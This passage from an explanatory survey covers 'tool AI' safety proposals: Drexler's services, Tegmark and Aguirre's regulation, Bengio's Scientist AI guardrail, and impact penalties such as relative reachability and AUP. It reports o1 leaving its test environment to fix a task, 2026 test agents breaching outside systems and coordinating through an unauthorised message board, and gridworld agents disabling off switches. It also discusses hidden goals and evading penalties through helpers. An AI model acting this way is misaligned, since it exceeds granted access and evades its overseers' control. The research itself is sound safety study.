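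Gwern's examples cover very different kinds of choice. Gwern counts it as an action when a neural network gives more weight to one part of its input than another, but a person can still make every decision even if the network processes a blurred corner of a photograph twice. AlphaGo learnt by acting, but only inside a game, and its users could have used it as a tool by having it display the best move. The learning argument is convincing about how to train a system, but much less so about whether the finished system needs the power to act in the world.

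The success of language models was also a problem for this part of the argument. They acquired very broad abilities by predicting a fixed collection of text, whereas Gwern had written that a tool can only make its best guess from a fixed set of data, and that more data of the same kind probably wouldn't help much. Gwern later added that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was surprisingly good at imitating agents even though it had learnt only from text. People write with aims in mind, so a model that predicts their writing also learns how people pursue those aims.

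Since 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics and programming. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It mentions a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to repair a broken task. One case can't establish the general claim, but it shows a model taking an unrequested step to finish its work. The record so far is mixed, since prediction from fixed data gave models most of their breadth, and trial and error then made them better at long tasks.

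### Drexler's bounded services

Gwern and Yudkowsky both assumed that the most capable AI would be a single system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that the most capable AI could be a large collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might translate documents and another might design aircraft parts, while others would coordinate the work or develop new services. Together they could do anything a general-purpose agent could, but none would pursue a long-term goal of its own.

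Drexler's main example was translation. A translator benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, and a superintelligent one might know more about them than any person. But its task is to turn one text into another, and the task ends when the translation is done. If its developers reward quality and efficiency, any effort it spends on influencing the wider world is wasted. Drexler concluded that a system could know a great deal without having ambitious goals.

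He also responded to the idea that AI would become superintelligent by rewriting itself. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, one after another. Progress would speed up as some AI services helped people build better ones, without any system needing to modify itself. Developers could keep this process separate from their products, and test each product before releasing it.

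Drexler thought that services could still cause harm. They could help people build dangerous agents, and competition might favour advice that people like over advice that is good for them. He suggested rewarding an adviser for how well its plan would work if the client adopted it, instead of for persuading the client to adopt it. Using several competing advisers and critics would also make it harder for any of them to deceive people, provided they could not easily cooperate.

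Four years later, in *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler compared this picture with language models. He thought his general account fitted AI development quite well, but he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He still saw no persuasive case for building powerful general agents, but thought people would probably build them.

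Present systems resemble Drexler's services in some respects. A coding agent may use a language model to plan, a search engine to find information and a compiler to check programs, and may give parts of the job to sub-agents. The models normally don't retrain themselves while they work, so development remains separate from use. But the sub-agents are often copies of the same general model with different instructions. The system may also set its own subtasks and run for hours, whereas Drexler wanted tasks with clear limits. Dividing a system into parts does not by itself make it a tool, because a company can build an agent out of services.

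### The revival of tool AI

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revived tool AI as a national strategy. He was responding to a proposal that democracies race ahead of China in AI and use their lead to secure a favourable peace. An arms race can leave the winner better off, but Tegmark called this a "suicide race" because he expected everyone to lose if either side built artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone knew how to control it. He defined AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

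Tegmark proposed that countries develop tool AI as fast as they like, subject to safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AGI only after showing with numbers that it was safe, just as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expected governments to adopt such standards out of self-interest, because no country benefits from letting its companies release something nobody can control. The United States and China could then coordinate their rules and press other countries to follow.

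Tegmark defined tool AI as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Karnofsky would have called a self-driving car an agent because it chooses and carries out its own actions, but Tegmark counts it as a tool. Because Tegmark's definition requires tools to be controllable, a regulator would have the difficult task of determining whether a system qualifies. Engineers can measure how often a jet engine fails by running it for thousands of hours, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how often a system more intelligent than its testers would escape their control.

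Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which he and Tegmark helped to found, defines AGI more precisely as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, but wants governments to prevent companies from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He would accept a superhuman Go program because it is narrow, and a knowledgeable chatbot if it depended on people to act.

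Aguirre proposes four measures:

- Companies would measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI models.
- Governments would cap that computing power, partly through security features built into the chips.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more limited systems would have some protection from this liability.
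- Regulation would become stricter as the risk increased, and the most dangerous systems would need guarantees of safety before anyone could build them.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these rules because only a few companies make the specialised chips. He doesn't rule out more autonomous systems for ever, but says humanity as a whole should decide whether to build them once it knows how to do so safely. Bengio's Scientist AI is part of the same revival, though it relies more on a new design than on a ban.

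### A ban on agents needs more than a design

Even if engineers built an excellent tool, someone else could still build an agent. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers banning agents while promoting language models as tools, but argues that people will probably make agents anyway. It adds that good tools could make this more dangerous, because the first powerful agents could use them to plan. It suggests that one possible conclusion is to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive before the tools become too good. That policy would be reckless unless agents were unavoidable, and whether they are is disputed.

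Karnofsky had considered a version of this objection in 2012. He argued that a programmer willing to release a dangerous agent to get ahead of rivals would probably ignore a theory of Friendly AI too, because following it would take time. In his view, the answer was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it implies that tool AI depends on law and security as well as engineering.

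Tegmark and Aguirre accept this, so their proposals are mostly about government. The proposals are weakest on autonomy, the property a regulator would find hardest to limit. Caps on computing power restrict how capable a model can become and how fast it can run. They do much less to separate tools from agents, because a developer can turn a trained language model into an agent by adding a fairly simple program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports back the results. Liability suits this problem better because it applies to what a developer releases and what happens afterwards.

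Events in 2026 gave governments and companies more reason to consider such limits. OpenAI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking ability. METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

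Tools would not necessarily be safe just because agents have drawbacks. A tool could still help someone who wanted to do harm, or present a dangerous plan that a hurried user would approve.

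## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals

Tegmark and Aguirre would rely mainly on governments to stop companies from building dangerous agents. Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wants to change how developers train AI, so that even a very capable system would have no goals of its own. His Scientist AI is the most fully developed current attempt to revive a non-agentic design. It would estimate the probability that a statement is true, and separate software would decide what to do with the answer.

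Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that the race to build general-purpose agents could end in catastrophe and that the world needed a safer but still useful alternative. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later described agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

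Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the most detailed account of the design. They blame two parts of current training for unwanted goals. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people. Bengio and colleagues call the result "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified and that may not be visible in the system's output.

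Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 to develop the system. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million and lists the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn among its backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives $40 million, which may be the same sum in Canadian dollars. The Gates Foundation has also supported LawZero.

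In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, which said it would use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada (LawZero, 2026). It expects Scientist AI to serve as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems do, to aid scientific research, and to help study the risks of AI and how to avoid them. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, but most of its known funding will come from the two governments if they pay the full amount.

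### Separating claims from facts

A language model learns from text more or less as people wrote it. Scientist AI's developers would first put the text through contextualisation, which labels each item as a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, a record that somebody said something, with the source and date attached.

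For example, the Flat Earth Society's website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training data would record only that the society said so in 2025, and the system would use all its evidence to judge whether the claim is true. A greeting or a statement of taste, such as "Red is the best color", is neither true nor false, but it is true that a particular person said it.

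The central part of the system, the predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the predictor might assign 5%. A language model instead calculates the probability that a given word comes next. If most people who write about a topic are wrong, a good imitation of their writing will be wrong too.

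Training pushes the predictor towards a Bayesian posterior. To calculate one, you start with a probability for each possible account of how the world works, giving simpler accounts more weight. You then raise the probability of accounts that fit the data well and lower the probability of those that fit it badly. Nobody can do this exactly for every possible account, so the predictor can only approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it reports this probability as well as it can, regardless of the answer's effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data.

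### The explainer

A second component, the explainer, proposes statements that might help to answer a question. The predictor then estimates how likely each of them is to be true. Suppose a company claims that its drug lowers blood pressure, and somebody asks whether an independent trial will agree. The explainer proposes the statement "the drug lowers blood pressure". If the predictor gives this a 40% chance of being true, and thinks the trial would agree 80% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false, the answer is

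0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

For harder questions, the explainer would propose several sets of statements, and the system would average the results. Users could read the statements to see how the system reached its answer.

When a source makes a claim, the explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. The predictor must therefore estimate whether the drug works, as well as what the company is likely to say about it. Bengio and colleagues expect facts to become central to the explanations because one fact can account for many claims. For example, if a compound has a certain property, that explains why chemists in several countries report it. Without this fact, a model would need a separate explanation for each report.

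They acknowledge that this is an assumption. A model might instead learn that "the drug works" means something like "most experts say the drug works", which would fit much of the data equally well. They suggest testing for this by asking the same question as a fact and as a claim, and checking whether the answers stay consistent when the question is reworded or translated.

### Consequence invariance

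Contextualisation is supposed to prevent imitation. To prevent the predictor from learning to influence people, Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant. Developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the effects its answers have, or are likely to have, once people read them. Under this rule, they also may not choose between saved versions of the model by comparing how each version's forecasts turned out after release. They can add those results to the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations.

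The aim is to remove the incentive an oracle can have to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. He has no reason to play badly if he is rewarded only for how well he explains past matches.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of a predictor with no preference among possible futures that were equally likely before training. They imagine shuffling those futures while leaving the past unchanged. Such a predictor's forecasts should change only as the shuffle requires.

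Their example is a marker that starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at each turn. Its chance of moving right is whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range comes true, so rewarding accuracy cannot stop the predictor from steering the marker. Left and right are otherwise interchangeable, so a predictor with no preference should treat them as mirror images. This gives the rule

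Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z),

where Q(right | z) is the forecast probability that the marker moves right from position z. The table compares two predictors that try to steer.

| Position | Forecast of moving right, steering towards 5 | What the rule requires, given the forecast on the other side | Forecast of moving right, steering towards 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
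| 3 | 75% | 25% | 25% |

The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks the rule at every position in the table, but the one that steers towards 0 satisfies it because 0 is its own mirror image. The rule also allows a predictor to pull the marker towards 5 when the marker is on the right, as long as it pulls equally hard towards −5 when the marker is on the left. In a variant where the positions form a ring and the marker starts at a random point, all positions are interchangeable, so the rule prevents steering towards any of them.

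The protection therefore depends on how many futures are interchangeable. Real outcomes such as a recession and a boom are seldom exactly interchangeable, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out how much protection remains when they aren't. They also apply the rule to the training process rather than the finished predictor, because a partly trained predictor will mistakenly treat some interchangeable outcomes differently. Training that treats 5 and −5 alike could still produce a predictor that happens to favour one of them, so they have to show that such an accident is unlikely to be dangerous.

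### The scaffold and the guardrail

Some software still has to decide which answers to release and which actions to take. Bengio and colleagues call this software the scaffold. They want all its goals and rules written in code that people can inspect, so that nothing depends on goals hidden inside a neural network.

To handle self-fulfilling forecasts, Scientist AI would predict what happens once people have read its answer, unlike a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read it. For the company in the section on oracles, it would forecast a profit of 10.5, the only forecast that comes true after publication. In the bank example, where three forecasts would come true, the scaffold could release the 10% forecast because it is the least harmful. The system would then influence the bank's customers, but according to a written rule that others could check.

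Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it doesn't. It withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that giving the user this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

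The guardrail measures the difference between the log-odds of harm with the answer and without it. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the answer raised the chance of harm from 1% to 30%, the log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75. A designer might set the limit at 0.1, which allows the odds to rise by about a tenth.

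When the system monitors an AI agent, the scaffold would run the same queries about the agent's proposed action and block the action if the risk were too high. LawZero thinks the guardrail would be harder to trick than a chatbot. The system would treat an instruction to ignore all previous instructions as a record that somebody wrote those words, and nothing in its training would teach it to obey them.

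### The safety bound

A perfectly trained predictor would match the Bayesian posterior, but real training stops short of perfection. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor along the way. Their main theorem is

ν_t(Q is dangerous) ≤ C_bad(H, A_safe) × R_shell(H, A_safe).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Q is the predictor, and t is the number of training steps so far.
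- ν_t is the probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced by step t. Training involves random choices, so the same method can produce different predictors.
- H is a harmful event that the designers specify, such as the system escaping human oversight.
- A_safe is the largest increase in the log-odds of H that the designers will accept over the system's whole period of use, compared with a system that never answers. Q is dangerous if it would exceed this limit even with the guardrail in place.
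- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any "loss band" before training starts. A loss band is a group of predictors with roughly the same training error.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors in any loss band.

If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. The proof is short. Each band's share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average across the bands can't be higher. Bengio and colleagues say themselves that the theorem is simple algebra once you accept the assumptions, which are much harder to establish:

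- Dangerous predictors are rare in every loss band before training.
- Training does not greatly increase their share of any band. Consequence invariance is the main reason for expecting this, because nothing in the training directly favours them.
- Nobody has chosen the starting probabilities or the data in order to steer the system towards harm.
- The guardrail would be safe enough if the predictor were perfect.

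The last assumption is necessary because small risks can compound. If each answer can raise the odds of harm by 10%, a hundred answers could raise them almost 14,000-fold in the worst case, turning a one-in-a-million chance into more than 1%.

The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which may be wrong. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, even a perfect predictor will underestimate it. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes of this kind, along with deliberate misuse and the interaction of several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, mentions some of these limits but also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That claim goes further than the theorem, which does not show that an accurate predictor is practical to build.

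### Does harm require coordinated mistakes?

Bengio and colleagues expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm usually takes many steps. They imagine a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make its users ill. Harming 100 people over 100 critical messages each would require the guardrail to approve 10,000 harmful messages. If 1% of predictors make each mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

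They say this calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But the argument is much less persuasive without that assumption. A neural network uses the same internal machinery for many questions, so one flaw can cause thousands of related mistakes. For instance, a network might underestimate harm whenever a conversation changes gradually. If 1% of predictors had this flaw and it led them to approve all 10,000 messages, the share of dangerous predictors would be 1%.

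Betley and colleagues (2025), whose work Bengio and colleagues cite, found that training a language model on a narrow task could make it misbehave across many subjects. Those models had already learnt to imitate people, which Scientist AI is designed to avoid, so the result may not apply to it. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that coordinated mistakes are rare.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate would fail if the dangerous mistakes lay in directions that barely affect training error. To test this, they propose training many predictors from different random starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar training errors. Finding many would refute the assumption behind the estimate, but the assumption could still be false if the search found none. For the accurate predictors that people would actually use, researchers cannot simply sample networks at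 that level of training error and count the dangerous ones, because a random starting point almost never gives an accurate network.

### Could goals arise anyway?

The basic training of a language model already nearly satisfies the informal version of consequence invariance, because the model predicts text that already exists. But the model can still imitate people who scheme or resist being stopped. The case for Scientist AI therefore depends heavily on contextualisation, the part of the design for which Bengio and colleagues list requirements but give no working method.

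Raymond D, a commenter on the 2025 paper, doubted that there is a firm line between predicting and acting. The paper had contrasted an AI that plays chess, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which has no such preference. He replied that he could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a player as soon as somebody labelled its outputs "moves". His example shows that people cannot tell whether a system is an agent just from the form of its output. But a program that rates moves honestly has no reason to misreport a rating in order to win, and the 2026 paper tries to secure this honesty.

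A harder objection is that the network might develop a goal that its developers never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden goal would either appear in the explainer's statements, where people could find it, or cause a pattern of wrong answers that training penalises. They admit that the network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words. The design solves only part of the problem of finding out what a model believes, which researchers call "eliciting latent knowledge". If the explanations look harmless, the safety argument again depends on dangerous patterns of error being rare.

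They also consider whether the predictor could conclude that a malicious agent is behind its data. They reply that an honest predictor would then expect that agent to cause harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. This reply seems right for a near-ideal predictor, but it would not help with one that had learnt to hide its conclusion.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A developer could turn Scientist AI into an agent by listing possible actions, using the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carrying out the one most likely to succeed. This agent could be unsafe even if the predictor were safe. The LessWrong post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that Bengio has not thought through what would happen if the project succeeded, and predicts that the project will run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

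LawZero says its current research includes building agents on top of the predictor, and Bengio described this as a longer-term aim in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. Such an agent's goals would be in code that people can read, and the guardrail would check each action. This could be safer than an agent whose goals are hidden in its network. But people would still have to specify the goal and the harms to avoid, and Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm that could withstand heavy optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Someone who obtained the predictor could also remove the guardrail. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio thinks even a safe method could be misused and wants strong governance alongside it.

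### Cost and progress so far

Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as intelligent as the agent it monitors, so LawZero would eventually have to match the most capable AI companies. Those companies have strong commercial reasons to keep building agents, and Infobae reports that Bengio has acknowledged most leading laboratories still favour them. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualised text loses none of the information in ordinary text, and that a predictor could in principle do whatever a language model can with the same data and computing power, but they have not tested this. Each guarded answer would also take several predictions, each of which might involve many statements from the explainer.

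Bengio told Wiblin that the project would not have to start from nothing, since it mainly changes the training objective and the data format. But training a full-sized model from scratch would be expensive, and the design rules out starting from an existing language model because it would already have learnt to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues still suggest retraining existing models on contextualised data in experiments, which could give early evidence of whether the method makes them safer or more accurate.

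As of December 2026, the published case for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and states that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. It cites work by Deleu and colleagues (2022), who used neural networks to estimate which causal structures best explain a set of data, as an early implementation. That work is much narrower than a predictor that can answer questions about the whole world. In November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as a system that researchers were building.

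## Impact measures: penalising side effects

Impact measures penalise an AI for changing the world more than its task requires. They began as a way to avoid having to list harms, whereas Scientist AI's guardrail can check only for harms that somebody has specified.

Suppose a household robot earns a point for reaching the far side of a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so a robot that is also rewarded for speed will knock it over. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need others for scratched floors, frightened cats, and so on. A general penalty on side effects would protect the vase even if nobody had thought of it.

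The penalty must still let the robot do its job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, note that a robot can cross the room without breaking the vase but cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe the aim as an AI that achieves something while doing as little else as possible, and call a formal definition of this "elusive".

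### Low-impact AI

Stuart Armstrong, one of the designers of the counterfactual oracle, made an early attempt at a definition with Benjamin Levinstein. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted even a careless goal such as "make paperclips" to be safe in a very powerful AI, which would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. They gave the AI the objective

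U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They capped u at a level that is fairly easy to reach, so that the AI could never justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain.

Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they suggested sending the "on" signal through a wire with a tiny chance of failure. The AI can then compare its predictions for the two cases.

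The difficulty is that everything an AI does changes the future in some way. In one of their examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and this decides a very close election. They did not want to count that as high impact, because nobody could have predicted it. They therefore proposed describing the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and defining impact as

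R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|.

Here V is one possible combination of values for all the measurements, and R is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any combination. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that no AI could seize power without disturbing some of the measurements. But there are so many combinations that each may be extremely unlikely whether or not the AI is turned on. The AI could then shift the world from one large set of combinations to another while R stayed close to zero. They allowed for other ways of combining the differences and suggested several alternative measures, including how hard it would be to tell years later that the AI had ever existed, but they tested none of these.

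### Relative reachability

Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind replaced the description of the whole world with a narrower question: which situations can the agent still bring about? At each step, the agent receives its task reward minus β × d, where β is a weight and d is the relative reachability penalty:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

- s is the current state of the world and s′ is the baseline state.
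- |S| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state x.
- R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it never can. In other versions, it shrinks with the number of steps needed.
- The max ensures that only losses of reachability count.

One example is a room with two rows of three squares. A robot starts at the top left and has to reach the top right, and a vase stands at the top middle. Going straight takes two steps and breaks the vase, while going round through the bottom row takes four.

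While the vase is whole, the robot can stand on any of the other five squares. Once the vase is broken, the robot can stand on any of the six, so there are 11 possible states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 11. If it steps onto the vase, it can reach only the six with a broken vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. In the simplest version, going round the vase has no penalty.

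### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured what an agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. They assumed that designers would often specify the wrong reward and correct it later. The agent should therefore avoid doing anything that would make the correct goal unattainable, even though nobody has told it what that goal is. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

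Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

- R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward for taking action a in state s.
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible.
- Scale(s) is the sum of the values Q_i(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.
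- λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the same room has a charger at the bottom right and the robot has three auxiliary goals. Each goal gives 1 point per time step while it is met, starting with the result of the next action. Points lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay, so a goal that is met from that result on is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The table shows the values for the robot's first move.

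| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Step onto the vase | Step down to go round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vase is whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The robot is at the charger | 7.29 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| The vase is broken | 9 | 10 | 8.1 |

Stepping onto the vase changes the three values by 10, 0.81 and 1, a penalty of 11.81. Stepping down changes them by 0, 0.81 and 0.9, a penalty of 1.71. Dividing by the scale of 26.29 gives scaled penalties of about 0.45 and 0.07. Over the whole trip, these add up to 0.50 for the straight route and 0.27 for the detour. If λ is 0.67 and the robot gets 1 point on arrival, however long the trip takes, its final score is 0.67 if it breaks the vase and 0.82 if it goes round.

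One of these goals rewards breaking the vase, but AUP still protects it. Turner and colleagues expected this because a drastic change affects how achievable many goals are, whether or not anyone wants them. AUP also penalises ordinary movement, because being nearer the charger or the vase changes what the robot could quickly do next. The simplest form of relative reachability avoids this drawback.

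### What the gridworlds showed

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Each one tested whether the agent would cause a particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it
- bumping into a person who was pacing back and forth
- disabling its own off switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
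- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

An agent scored 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it could not observe this penalty. In the off-switch world, it could not complete the task without disabling the switch, so the best result was to leave the task unfinished. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes with 30 auxiliary goals, which were random numbers assigned to the states without reference to crates or people.

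The basic version of AUP failed the off-switch test, for a reason discussed below. In the crate world, it caused the side effect when λ was too small. With λ above 1, it never finished any task by reaching the goal square. Doing so ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent received a negative reward of 1 − λ. Most surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough. If an agent's prospects under different goals were unrelated, AUP would have needed a huge number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate.

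Krakovna and colleagues designed their gridworlds to expose bad incentives. They compared relative reachability and AUP's measure with a simpler penalty on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. The simpler penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. This penalty failed the crate test with every baseline they tried. Relative reachability and AUP's measure passed all their tests, but only with a baseline recalculated at every step.

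These worlds were so small that a program could list every state. In 2020, Turner and two colleagues tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of larger, randomly generated puzzles based on John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns and can destroy others in the process. With a single, randomly generated auxiliary goal, the AUP agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with modest overhead. This was good evidence that the method could work beyond tiny worlds, although SafeLife is still a game in which doing nothing is always possible.

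### Choosing a baseline

Using the agent's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

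Comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, which is close to the baseline Armstrong and Levinstein chose, removes the incentive to interfere with the customer. But it creates another problem when the agent's job is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

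Both teams therefore preferred a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back would bring a new penalty. This solves both the sushi and the vase problems in the gridworlds.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment also removes an agent's incentive to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. Suppose a robot opens a door and the draught is about to knock over a vase. If the robot does nothing now, the vase will break, so the baseline includes a broken vase. Relative reachability gives the robot no reason to shut the door, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) may even penalise it for doing so. The robot should have been penalised for the danger when it opened the door, but that requires it to predict delayed effects.

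The off-switch test shows how easily a one-step comparison can miss such effects. The agent had two steps to disable the switch before it was shut down. If it did nothing on the first, it could still disable the switch on the second, so acting at once hardly changed its prospects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point per step for staying on, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by 0.4%, the rate in the experiments. Disabling the switch is then worth 250 points and waiting one step is worth 249, so the penalty is 1. Compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 250. Both teams fix this by simulating what would follow if the agent did nothing for several more steps. This works if the agent has an accurate model of the world, which is possible in a gridworld, but real agents usually lack one.

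AUP and relative reachability also treat increases in an agent's abilities differently. Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, does not penalise them. Turner and colleagues designed AUP to penalise them because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. As a result, AUP also penalises useful gains in ability.

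### Setting the weight

If the weight on impact is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which seemed to work in their gridworlds.

Armstrong and Levinstein had doubted that this would be safe with a powerful AI. Designers might lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next reduction might take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might be no safe setting. Even the news that the AI had acted could influence economic policy and later AI research, so every visible action might count as a large impact. The gridworld results do not resolve this doubt, since nothing outside those worlds reacts to the agent.

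### Helpers and large tasks

An agent might also evade a penalty by building a helper. AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could do, and the helper might have no penalty of its own. If the helper obeyed the agent, the agent's abilities would grow and the agent would incur a penalty. But if the helper ignored the agent's orders and limited the agent's options to what they would have been anyway, the penalty would stay small while the helper made large changes to the world. Neither formula has a built-in defence against this.

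Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of whole worlds should count the effects of anything the AI builds, so the AI would be less able to avoid the penalty by acting through its creations. They worried, however, that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the others, but called this a patch and warned that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the design is safe.

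Some tasks need a large effect. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, a low-impact AI won't aim the laser that could deflect it. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed splitting the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and considers only cases in which Bob is switched off. In those cases the laser misses because it has no vertical coordinate, so her answer has little impact and she gives it correctly. Bob does the same with the vertical coordinate, considering only cases in which Alice is switched off. Their combined answers deflect the asteroid, and neither AI has a reason to put anything dangerous in its answer.

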